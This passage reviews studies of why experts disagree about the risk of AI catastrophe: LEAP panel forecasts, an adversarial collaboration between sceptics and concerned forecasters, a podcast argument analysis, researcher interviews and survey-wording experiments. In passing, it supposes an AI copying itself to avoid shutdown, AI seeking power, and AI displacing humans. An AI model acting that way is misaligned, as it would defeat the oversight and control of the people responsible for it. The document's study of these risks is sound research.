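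Forecasts from real experts show a similar dependence, in this case on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If, for simplicity, those are the only two cases, someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 10% chance would put the overall risk at 2.8%, while someone who accepts them but gives it a 50% chance would put the risk at 6%.

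A study therefore has to ask people directly how likely doom is *given* AGI before it can interpret a correlation between timelines and P(doom) as bias. It can then test whether timelines correlate with that conditional probability. If researchers instead calculate the probability by dividing P(doom) by P(AGI), anyone who carelessly overstates P(AGI) will seem to think AGI is less dangerous, which can create a spurious negative correlation.

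The condition should also specify when AGI arrives. In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic LEAP forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt, much as Kokotajlo argued in reply to Heninger. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 therefore has a reason to expect more danger from it than someone who expects it in 2080 does. Asking both of them about AGI that arrives in 2030 removes this reason for disagreement. If people with short timelines still expected more danger, a general factor of doom would be a more plausible explanation, though a shared theory of how AI works could also explain both beliefs.

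### Uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP

LEAP began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers its first three surveys. The 339 experts who completed at least one of these surveys included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. LEAP pays experts for taking part and offers prizes for accuracy.

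When a question is about a quantity, LEAP usually asks for quantiles. Experts give a low figure, a central forecast and a high figure, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below. One question was what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median low figure was 9%, the median central forecast 18% and the median high figure 28%. The experts' central forecasts were spread about as widely as this range, with a quarter at 9% or less and a quarter at 30% or more.

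Murphy and colleagues separate these two kinds of variation by fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and pooling the distributions. The variance of the pool then has two parts:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters' means

Suppose Lena expects AI to assist 10% of work hours and Marco expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within forecasters is then 10² = 100. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between forecasters is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from the forecasters' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

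The experts' real forecasts gave almost the same split. Across all the questions where they could give a range, 49% of the variation came from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between forecasters.

The split depends on people's confidence as well as on how far apart they are. If Lena and Marco keep the same central forecasts but each cut their standard deviation to 5 points, the variance within forecasters falls to 25 and disagreement's share of the total rises to 80%. Among the public, uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variation. Members of the public may disagree more than experts do, or they may just be more confident.

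Dimensions and camps are both patterns in the 51%, but the decomposition can't show them because it treats each question separately. The split could be 51% to 49% whether the same experts gave the highest forecasts on every question or different experts did each time. There could be a strong general factor in the first case and no structure at all in the second.

These percentages also don't apply to P(doom), which is a single probability for an event that either happens or doesn't. For such an event, the variance within a forecaster is *p*(1 − *p*). If one forecaster says 5% and another says 25%, the average variance within forecasters is 0.1175 and the variance between them is 0.01. Disagreement is then only 8% of the total variance, even though one forecaster thinks the disaster is five times as likely as the other does.

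### Professions and schools of thought

Murphy and colleagues compared the four professions on 68 forecasts about the progress and impact of AI. Four professions make six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

These tests could have missed small differences between professions. But with about 70 people in each profession, a test would usually detect a gap of half a standard deviation, which would account for only about 6% of the variance in forecasts across two equal-sized groups. The result is therefore good evidence that the forecasters were not divided into camps by these professions, with optimistic engineers on one side and sceptical economists on the other, for example.

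Experts could still be divided into camps that cut across professions. One expert wrote that there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Both views might be found in every profession, which would make the professions' forecasts look alike.

LEAP's result is also compatible with Field's finding that safety researchers had distinctive views, because LEAP doesn't treat them as a separate profession. It does record ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, and it counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as having such ties. People with these ties were 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave them less weight to correct for this, the overall results hardly changed. That is only indirect evidence that their views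 are typical, because a minority can hold unusual views without moving the median much. LEAP's first three surveys were also mainly about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it, while Field's statements were mostly about danger.

Murphy and colleagues planned to look for "schools of thought", groups of forecasters who give similar answers across many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published this analysis or a table of correlations between questions. Its summaries of later surveys, through the tenth (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*), mostly report medians for one question at a time.

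In its summary of the ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each expert's estimate of catastrophic risk from AI by their estimate of catastrophic risk from all causes. The median share was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts therefore don't raise their estimates of every danger by the same proportion when they imagine faster AI. These medians don't show whether the experts who worry most about AI also worry most about other catastrophes.

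The fourth survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, found that people who agreed about the direction of AI's effects often had very different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. A method that grouped people only by their forecasts could put both kinds of forecaster in the same camp and miss this important difference.

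The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because LEAP questions often cover several dates and quantiles. They therefore provide less information about schools of thought than forecasts on 68 separate questions would, and it would be safer to use one forecast per question when looking for such schools.

LEAP already has most of the data it needs to test for a general factor of doom. In April and May 2026, it asked experts for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2050. Asking the two questions separately distinguishes experts who doubt that AGI will ever arrive from those who expect it late. The next survey asked about catastrophe given slow and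 rapid progress. The institute could link each expert's answers across the two surveys to see whether people with shorter timelines also expect more danger from the same rate of progress. The test would work best with the rapid scenario, since *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* disputes the wording of the slow one.

### Progress in AI and its economic effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports conditional forecasts about the economy from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

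Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the moderate scenario it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid scenario it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid scenario 14%. Their median forecasts for annual US economic growth in the five years to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate scenario, 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall.

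Karger and colleagues asked whether economists disagree because they expect AI to develop differently or because they expect different results from the same AI. Tom Cunningham had argued in a 2025 essay that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variance in forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Economic growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 |
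|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For economic growth in 2030, the two kinds of disagreement together make up 16.4% of the variance. Almost all of this disagreement is about how fast the economy will grow at a given level of AI progress, which contradicts Cunningham's view.

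The figure of 0.3% is small even though economists disagree about AI progress. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between about 7% and 20%. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they don't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.5% without it. If one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other gives it 20%, their overall forecasts are 2.57% and 2.70%. If they instead agreed on the probability but differed by one percentage point about growth in every scenario, their overall forecasts would be one point apart.

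That last disagreement, however, might have nothing to do with AI. One economist may just be more pessimistic about American growth, perhaps because the population is ageing. The method counts this as disagreement within a scenario, so the 16.1% overstates how much economists disagree about AI's effects. It would be better to measure how much each person's forecast changes between the slow and rapid scenarios, and then compare those changes.

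The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists disagreed more about the chance of slow progress, which the middle half put between 17% and 60%, than about the chance of rapid progress. The 16.1% therefore also includes any effect of that disagreement. The effect is probably small, because the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points. With so small a difference, this disagreement would account for less than 2% of the total variance.

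Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people reading the same scenario may have imagined different things, from AI that barely qualifies as rapid progress to something far more powerful. They think the effect was limited, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also concede that their sample may not include people with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth, even if he is wrong about these 69 economists.

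The study found only a weak link between expectations about AI and expectations about the economy. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability tended to forecast slightly higher growth, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with other economists'. Policy preferences were not closely tied to forecasts either. The public's growth forecasts were close to the economists', yet 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

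Beliefs about AI progress may matter more for catastrophe than for growth, because LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. People who accepted these figures and disagreed only about the speed of progress would give answers that differed by at most a factor of five. That is tiny compared with the spread in the 2022 tournament, where the 95th percentile was almost 400,000 times the 5th. The comparison is rough because the tournament forecasts were about extinction and LEAP's were about the deaths of more than 10% of people, but it suggests that most of the disagreement about P(doom) is about how dangerous advanced AI would be, not how soon it will arrive.

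### Timelines and P(doom) in the same sample

Published correlations between timelines and P(doom) are scarce. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the clearest one, a correlation of −0.25 among attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, so timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variance in their P(doom).

The product rule probably explains very little of this correlation. Everyone in the sample gave a year between 2027 and 2045 for a 50% chance of AGI, so most of them presumably thought AGI was very likely by 2100. If P(AGI by 2100) is close to 100% for nearly everyone, it can't explain large differences in P(doom). If the correlation isn't due to chance, it must come mostly from something else, such as the belief that early AGI leaves less time to prepare, a shared theory of AI, or a general feeling of doom.

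Among AI researchers in general, the product rule would have a larger effect. A commenter on the survey estimated from a graph of a 2023 survey of researchers that the middle half of their median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a more demanding standard than AGI, but many of these researchers may still seriously doubt that AGI will arrive this century. Those who doubt it should give a lower P(doom) for 2100, even if they think AGI would be very dangerous. The product rule alone could produce a correlation of −0.25 in that group.

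## Interviews, recorded debates and structured arguments between opponents

People can give the same probability of an AI catastrophe for very different reasons. Suppose two people both put the chance of one this century at 0.1%. The first thinks AGI is more than a century away. The second expects it within ten years but thinks that killing everyone on Earth would be nearly impossible, even for a very capable machine. A sudden leap in AI's abilities should worry the first person but hardly affect the second. Because P(doom) figures don't capture this difference, researchers have also studied the arguments people give in debates, on a podcast and in interviews.

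### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023 and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 22 participants were split into two groups of 11, the sceptics and the concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

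The groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups' views barely converged. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This closed about a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but only about 8% in log odds. Some of the movement had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

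Scholars commonly keep their beliefs after collaborating with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about their own collaborations and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. The two groups used the same form of argument. Sceptics said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and a concerned participant replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

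The study can't show whether opinion as a whole splits into two camps, because the organisers deliberately recruited people from the two ends. Even so, the groups' final estimates nearly overlapped. The most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%.

### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts that took about ten minutes each, then chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

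For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and what their P(doom) would be after a yes. The organisers then calculated the P(doom) after a no, since a person's present estimate should be the average of the two:

P(doom) = P(yes) × P(doom, given yes) + P(no) × P(doom, given no)

In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant has a P(doom) of 25%. They think there is a 20% chance that the crux resolves yes, which would lower their P(doom) to 6.2%. If it resolves no, their P(doom) would have to rise to (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) / 0.8 = 29.7%.

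The score, called the value of information, measures how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their belief. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a question that scores zero. A participant with the alias Eve thought there was a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Her P(doom) was 3% and would still be 3% if such an attack happened.

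Rosenberg and colleagues compare each crux with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. A standard way to make such a comparison is to measure uncertainty as entropy:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A probability of 25% has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The participant above would have 0.335 bits left after a yes and 0.878 after a no, for an average of 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769. The crux removes 0.042 bits on average, or about 5% of the uncertainty, while the oracle would remove all of it. The report's other example is a sceptic at 1% who would move to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no. That crux removes about 9% of the uncertainty. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

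Another score measures how far an answer should narrow the gap between two people. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Nadia and Otto, show why it is hard to do better. Nadia's P(doom) is 25%. She thinks METR has a 60% chance of finding such an AI, and she would move to 35% if it did and 10% if it didn't. Otto's P(doom) is 1%. He gives the finding a 20% chance, and he would move to 3% with it and 0.5% without it. The gap between them is 24 points now and would be 32 points after the finding or 9.5 without it. If the true chance of the finding is 40%, midway between their forecasts, the expected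 gap is 18.5 points.

But suppose Otto also gave the finding a 60% chance and still had a P(doom) of 1%. The expected gap would stay at 24 points, because each person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later. Answering a question can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if people also disagree about the answer. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction, so short-term cruxes could resolve little of their disagreement.

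The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much resolving a crux can narrow the disagreement. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of it rising to 1% or higher. And if Otto's estimate triples, the gap in percentage points hardly changes, so most of any narrowing has to come from a change in Nadia's estimate.

### What still divided the groups

The two groups mostly differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes for both groups, although people often argue about them. In the 2022 tournament, for example, experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in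 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in 2025. The experts came closer, but such a milestone is probably weak evidence about which group is right about extinction.

One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. The result also fits Converse's idea that people learn from one another which beliefs go together. If so, a group's views could move together without each member judging every issue separately.

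Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median for the concerned group was 88%. If only AI this powerful could cause the catastrophe, these figures imply that the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. This rough calculation from medians suggests that the groups disagree almost entirely about what would happen after powerful AI arrives.

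Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the remaining disagreement:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The concerned group was more pessimistic about all four components, as Heninger's general factor of doom would predict. But the organisers had chosen the groups for their opposite overall forecasts, so differences on the components were to be expected. A better test would be whether these beliefs also correlate within each group.

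The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some of that gap may come from how people interpreted the question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it covered people who defer to AI advisers that serve them well, or who gradually turn themselves into artificial minds.

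Finally, the groups differed in how they reason about the future. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. Trust in long arguments could be a separate dimension of disagreement, since it would affect a person's views on many subjects besides AI.

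### Arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), a revised version of a 2025 paper, Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed what guests said about the risks of AI on *Lex Fridman Podcast* episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. The guests had mostly never debated one another.

The table lists five types of premise, gives an example of each, and shows how often each occurred in arguments about existential risk. A root disagreement is one that does not depend on another disagreement between the same two speakers.

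| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of all disagreements | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Good AIs can be used against rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy, implied) | 38.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
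| Value claim | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 16.6% | 16.1% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Permanent control of AGI is like a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) | 5.5% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised each guest's remarks about AI, then extracted the conclusions and the premises behind them, adding unstated premises where an argument needed them. GPT-4.1 compared their results and made the final decision.

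The models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker gives 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these pairs as conflicting, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. The share was only 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on relationships, so people on opposite sides of those debates could often both be right.

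The models searched the conflicting pairs for premises that could not both be true and labelled each clash by type. They then assessed whether settling one disagreement would also settle another. Between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy they found seven disagreements, including three roots, which did not depend on any other disagreement. One root was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four disagreements depended on it, including whether explicit guardrails can guarantee obedience. The other two roots were whether good AIs can make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies when there is no second chance.

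Causal claims and forecasts together made up about two thirds of root disagreements but only 39% of premises. Opponents mentioned current facts much more often than they disagreed about them. Speakers on the same side also gave many different reasons. Koçak and colleagues list 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic causal stories, and the most common pessimistic one, about a misaligned superintelligence, appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning. They sum up the debate as a single contrast between AI as something people design and AI as something that emerges beyond their foresight. This contrast resembles Field's "tool" and "agent" worldviews, but it comes from the researchers' reading of the stories, not from a statistical test for dimensions.

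### How far to trust the podcast figures

Two doctoral students checked the extraction. They extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed the 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from the same summaries. Both students accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. This is good evidence that the models could extract arguments from a summary. But models had also written the summaries, and the students did not check how the models classified the disagreements.

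That classification is less certain. Both models found the same conflict in about 74% of cases on existential risk, and when they did, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. In 72.5% of disagreements, both models matched the final decision about whether the disagreement was a root.

The finding about values depends heavily on that last decision. Value claims made up about 17% of premises and 16% of all disagreements, so people disagreed about values roughly in proportion to how often they raised them. The share fell to 11% only among root disagreements. If the models too readily treated disagreements about values as consequences of something else, values would look less fundamental than they are.

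The results also depend on how premises are categorized. An earlier version of the paper, *Why They Disagree*, used four types of premise and had no separate category for forecasts. If forecasts and current facts were counted as one type, that type would account for 49% of premises and 45% of root disagreements. Causal claims would still be overrepresented among root disagreements, but forecasts would not. Forecasts and causal claims are also hard to separate. When Sam Altman predicted that AI would make everyone richer and Ray Dalio said that automation widens wealth gaps, the models classified the clash as causal, although Altman's premise was a forecast. The combined share of two thirds for forecasts and causal claims is therefore more reliable than the separate figures.

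Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. For example, a root disagreement between Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky was whether arguments for existential risk can be tested. The models classified it as factual but classified Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof as a value claim. This gap matters because the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments.

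The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so each conclusion appears in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues account for this by resampling the conclusions. The resulting 95% interval is 6 to 17 percentage points for the excess of causal claims among root disagreements, and 11 to 19 points for the excess of forecasts. But they resample conclusions, not people, so a guest who reached several conclusions still counts several times.

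All the guests appeared on one podcast, whose host likes technical questions. A host who asked what risks are worth taking for a cure for cancer would probably hear more about values. Speakers left 42.5% of the value premises in the whole collection unstated, and the models inferred these by assuming that the speaker was coherent. That assumption could make people's beliefs look better connected than they are. As Koçak and colleagues point out, the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that led them to their opinion.

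### Interviews with AI researchers

An interviewer can ask a person to explain an answer, which isn't possible with a podcast transcript. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, out of 182 people invited. They asked about AI that can do AI research, which might lead to a cycle in which each AI helps produce a better one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI.

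The researchers mostly agreed that AI would move from helping programmers to working on its own, but they disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Those at the leading AI companies usually saw a fairly clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven interviewees mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, which many thought would be harder for AI. Someone who doubts that AI will have good research ideas and someone who worries about a chip shortage might predict the same late date, but different evidence should change their minds.

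The interviewees also offered explanations for one another's views. People from the companies said they had watched AI improve quickly and had seen earlier objections fail. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises, and one said that bringing up an intelligence explosion could make someone look like "a bit of a crackpot". Some noted that companies have investors to impress, and others said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Experience, career pressure and self-selection could each produce a group whose members share several beliefs, even if those beliefs have no logical connection.

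This is only a tendency. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a leading company expected gradual change. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Answers from the much larger LEAP panel differed little between professions, though the questions were different and the analysis did not compare the leading companies with universities.

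The counts are also unreliable. Field coded the themes alone, Claude sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts, and no one checked how well two coders would agree. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves, but the results section says that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did.

The interviewees were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI crossed them. The objections were mostly practical. A precise limit may miss the real danger, governments may be unable to check compliance, and a limit set too early could block useful work. Several interviewees preferred rules requiring companies to report what they are doing.

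Vael Gates had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers, and Field used some of those interviews to write survey items. The interviews also drew objections about what will happen or how AI works, such as the claim that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. But Gates had asked for reactions to the standard arguments for existential risk, and people who hear a causal argument naturally reply to its steps.

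### Whether the studies agree about values

All these studies found that people argued mainly about what AI will do and why. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their conclusion that the dispute over existential risk is not mainly a moral one. It is independent in some ways. The participants were anonymous forecasters instead of podcast guests, and they had two months to bring out unstated assumptions. No language model was used to classify their disagreements, so a flaw in the models' labels can't explain why the two studies' findings agree.

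Both studies' designs, however, favour finding disagreements about what will happen over disagreements about values. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement (poor engagement, short-term expectations, long-term expectations and broader worldviews), but not differences in moral values. Their participants also argued about a probability, which people with opposite values can still agree on. The podcast study paired people according to whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about existential risk, which is also a difference over what will happen. The agreement between the studies is therefore good evidence that people's estimates of the risk differ because of causal beliefs and forecasts, but weak evidence that values play little part in the dispute over what to do.

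People with very different estimates of the risk can favour the same policy. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". People who share an estimate can also favour opposite policies. To find out how much values matter, researchers could ask people for their P(doom) and for the highest risk of extinction they would accept in return for a stated benefit, such as curing most diseases. If the risk people would accept predicted support for a halt among those with the same P(doom), values would be an important part of the disagreement, and one that these studies were not designed to detect.

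## Experiments on how the wording of questions changes the answers

Survey answers depend partly on the wording of the questions. Researchers can measure this with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different version of a question. The groups should hold much the same opinions, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. If the versions have the same substance, the gap is a framing effect.

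AI Impacts included several experiments on question wording in a survey it ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Many of their forecasts are out of date after three years of fast progress, but the differences between answers to different wordings are still informative. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them.

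### Every task or every occupation

One group of 1,714 researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group of 774 forecast the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this point for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116. These dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

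The two versions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents considered physical work only when they read about occupations, or forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

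The 2025 journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a third way of estimating a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, and the researchers extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, while asking directly gave 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations. The projection makes the date for occupations look like an outlier, but it doesn't show that the date for tasks is right, because it ignores any acceleration and covers one field at a time.

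### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also asked all its timeline questions in two formats. In the fixed-probability format, respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-year format, they gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. A consistent forecaster should describe the same beliefs either way. If Petra thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will master every task within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance and "50%" when asked about 20 years.

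The fixed-probability group put the 50% point 17 years away, while the fixed-year group put it 34 years away. The fixed-year format had also produced later dates in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, which makes the headline date of 2047 a blend of two different forecasts. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year change in the headline date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

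Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on another subject in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have experiences of its own, such as seeing something or feeling pain. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Chance by 2034 (fixed date) | Chance by 2100 (fixed date) | Year with a 50% chance (fixed probability) | Year with a 90% chance (fixed probability) |
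|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 25% | 70% | 2050 | 2100 |
| US public | 30% | 60% | 2050 | 2075 |

The public's answers conflict sharply. The median chance by 2100 was 60% when the question fixed the year, but the chance reached 90% by 2075 when the question fixed the probability. One reason is that respondents couldn't answer "never" in the fixed-probability format. At least half of the public put the chance that AI will never have such experiences at 25% or more. On that view, the chance never reaches 90%, but the question made these respondents name a year when it would. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the dates earlier and less reliable.

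They then fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between people's median forecasts in the two formats (*p* = 0.88). So the format seems to have had little effect on the middle of people's forecasts on this subject, though it clearly affected the later dates. In AI Impacts' survey, by contrast, the 17-year gap was in the middle of the forecast. The surveys differ in subject, sample and the dates they offered, and a researcher can't assume that a format effect on one question will carry over to another.

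### Four versions of the extinction question

Everyone who finished AI Impacts' survey gave a probability for something like human extinction in two places. One was a direct question that came in three versions, and each respondent saw only one version.

| Cause of extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
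| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, but respondents gave it higher probabilities. With groups of this size, chance would produce a 3.2-point gap in the means less than once in a hundred surveys. The smaller 2022 survey also had a gap in the same direction. Naming a specific cause may make the disaster easier to imagine.

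The 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Either most researchers think that a catastrophe, if it comes, will come within 100 years, or they pay little attention to the date in the question. These answers give some reason to doubt that the deadline matters as much as people usually assume when they compare P(doom) figures with different deadlines.

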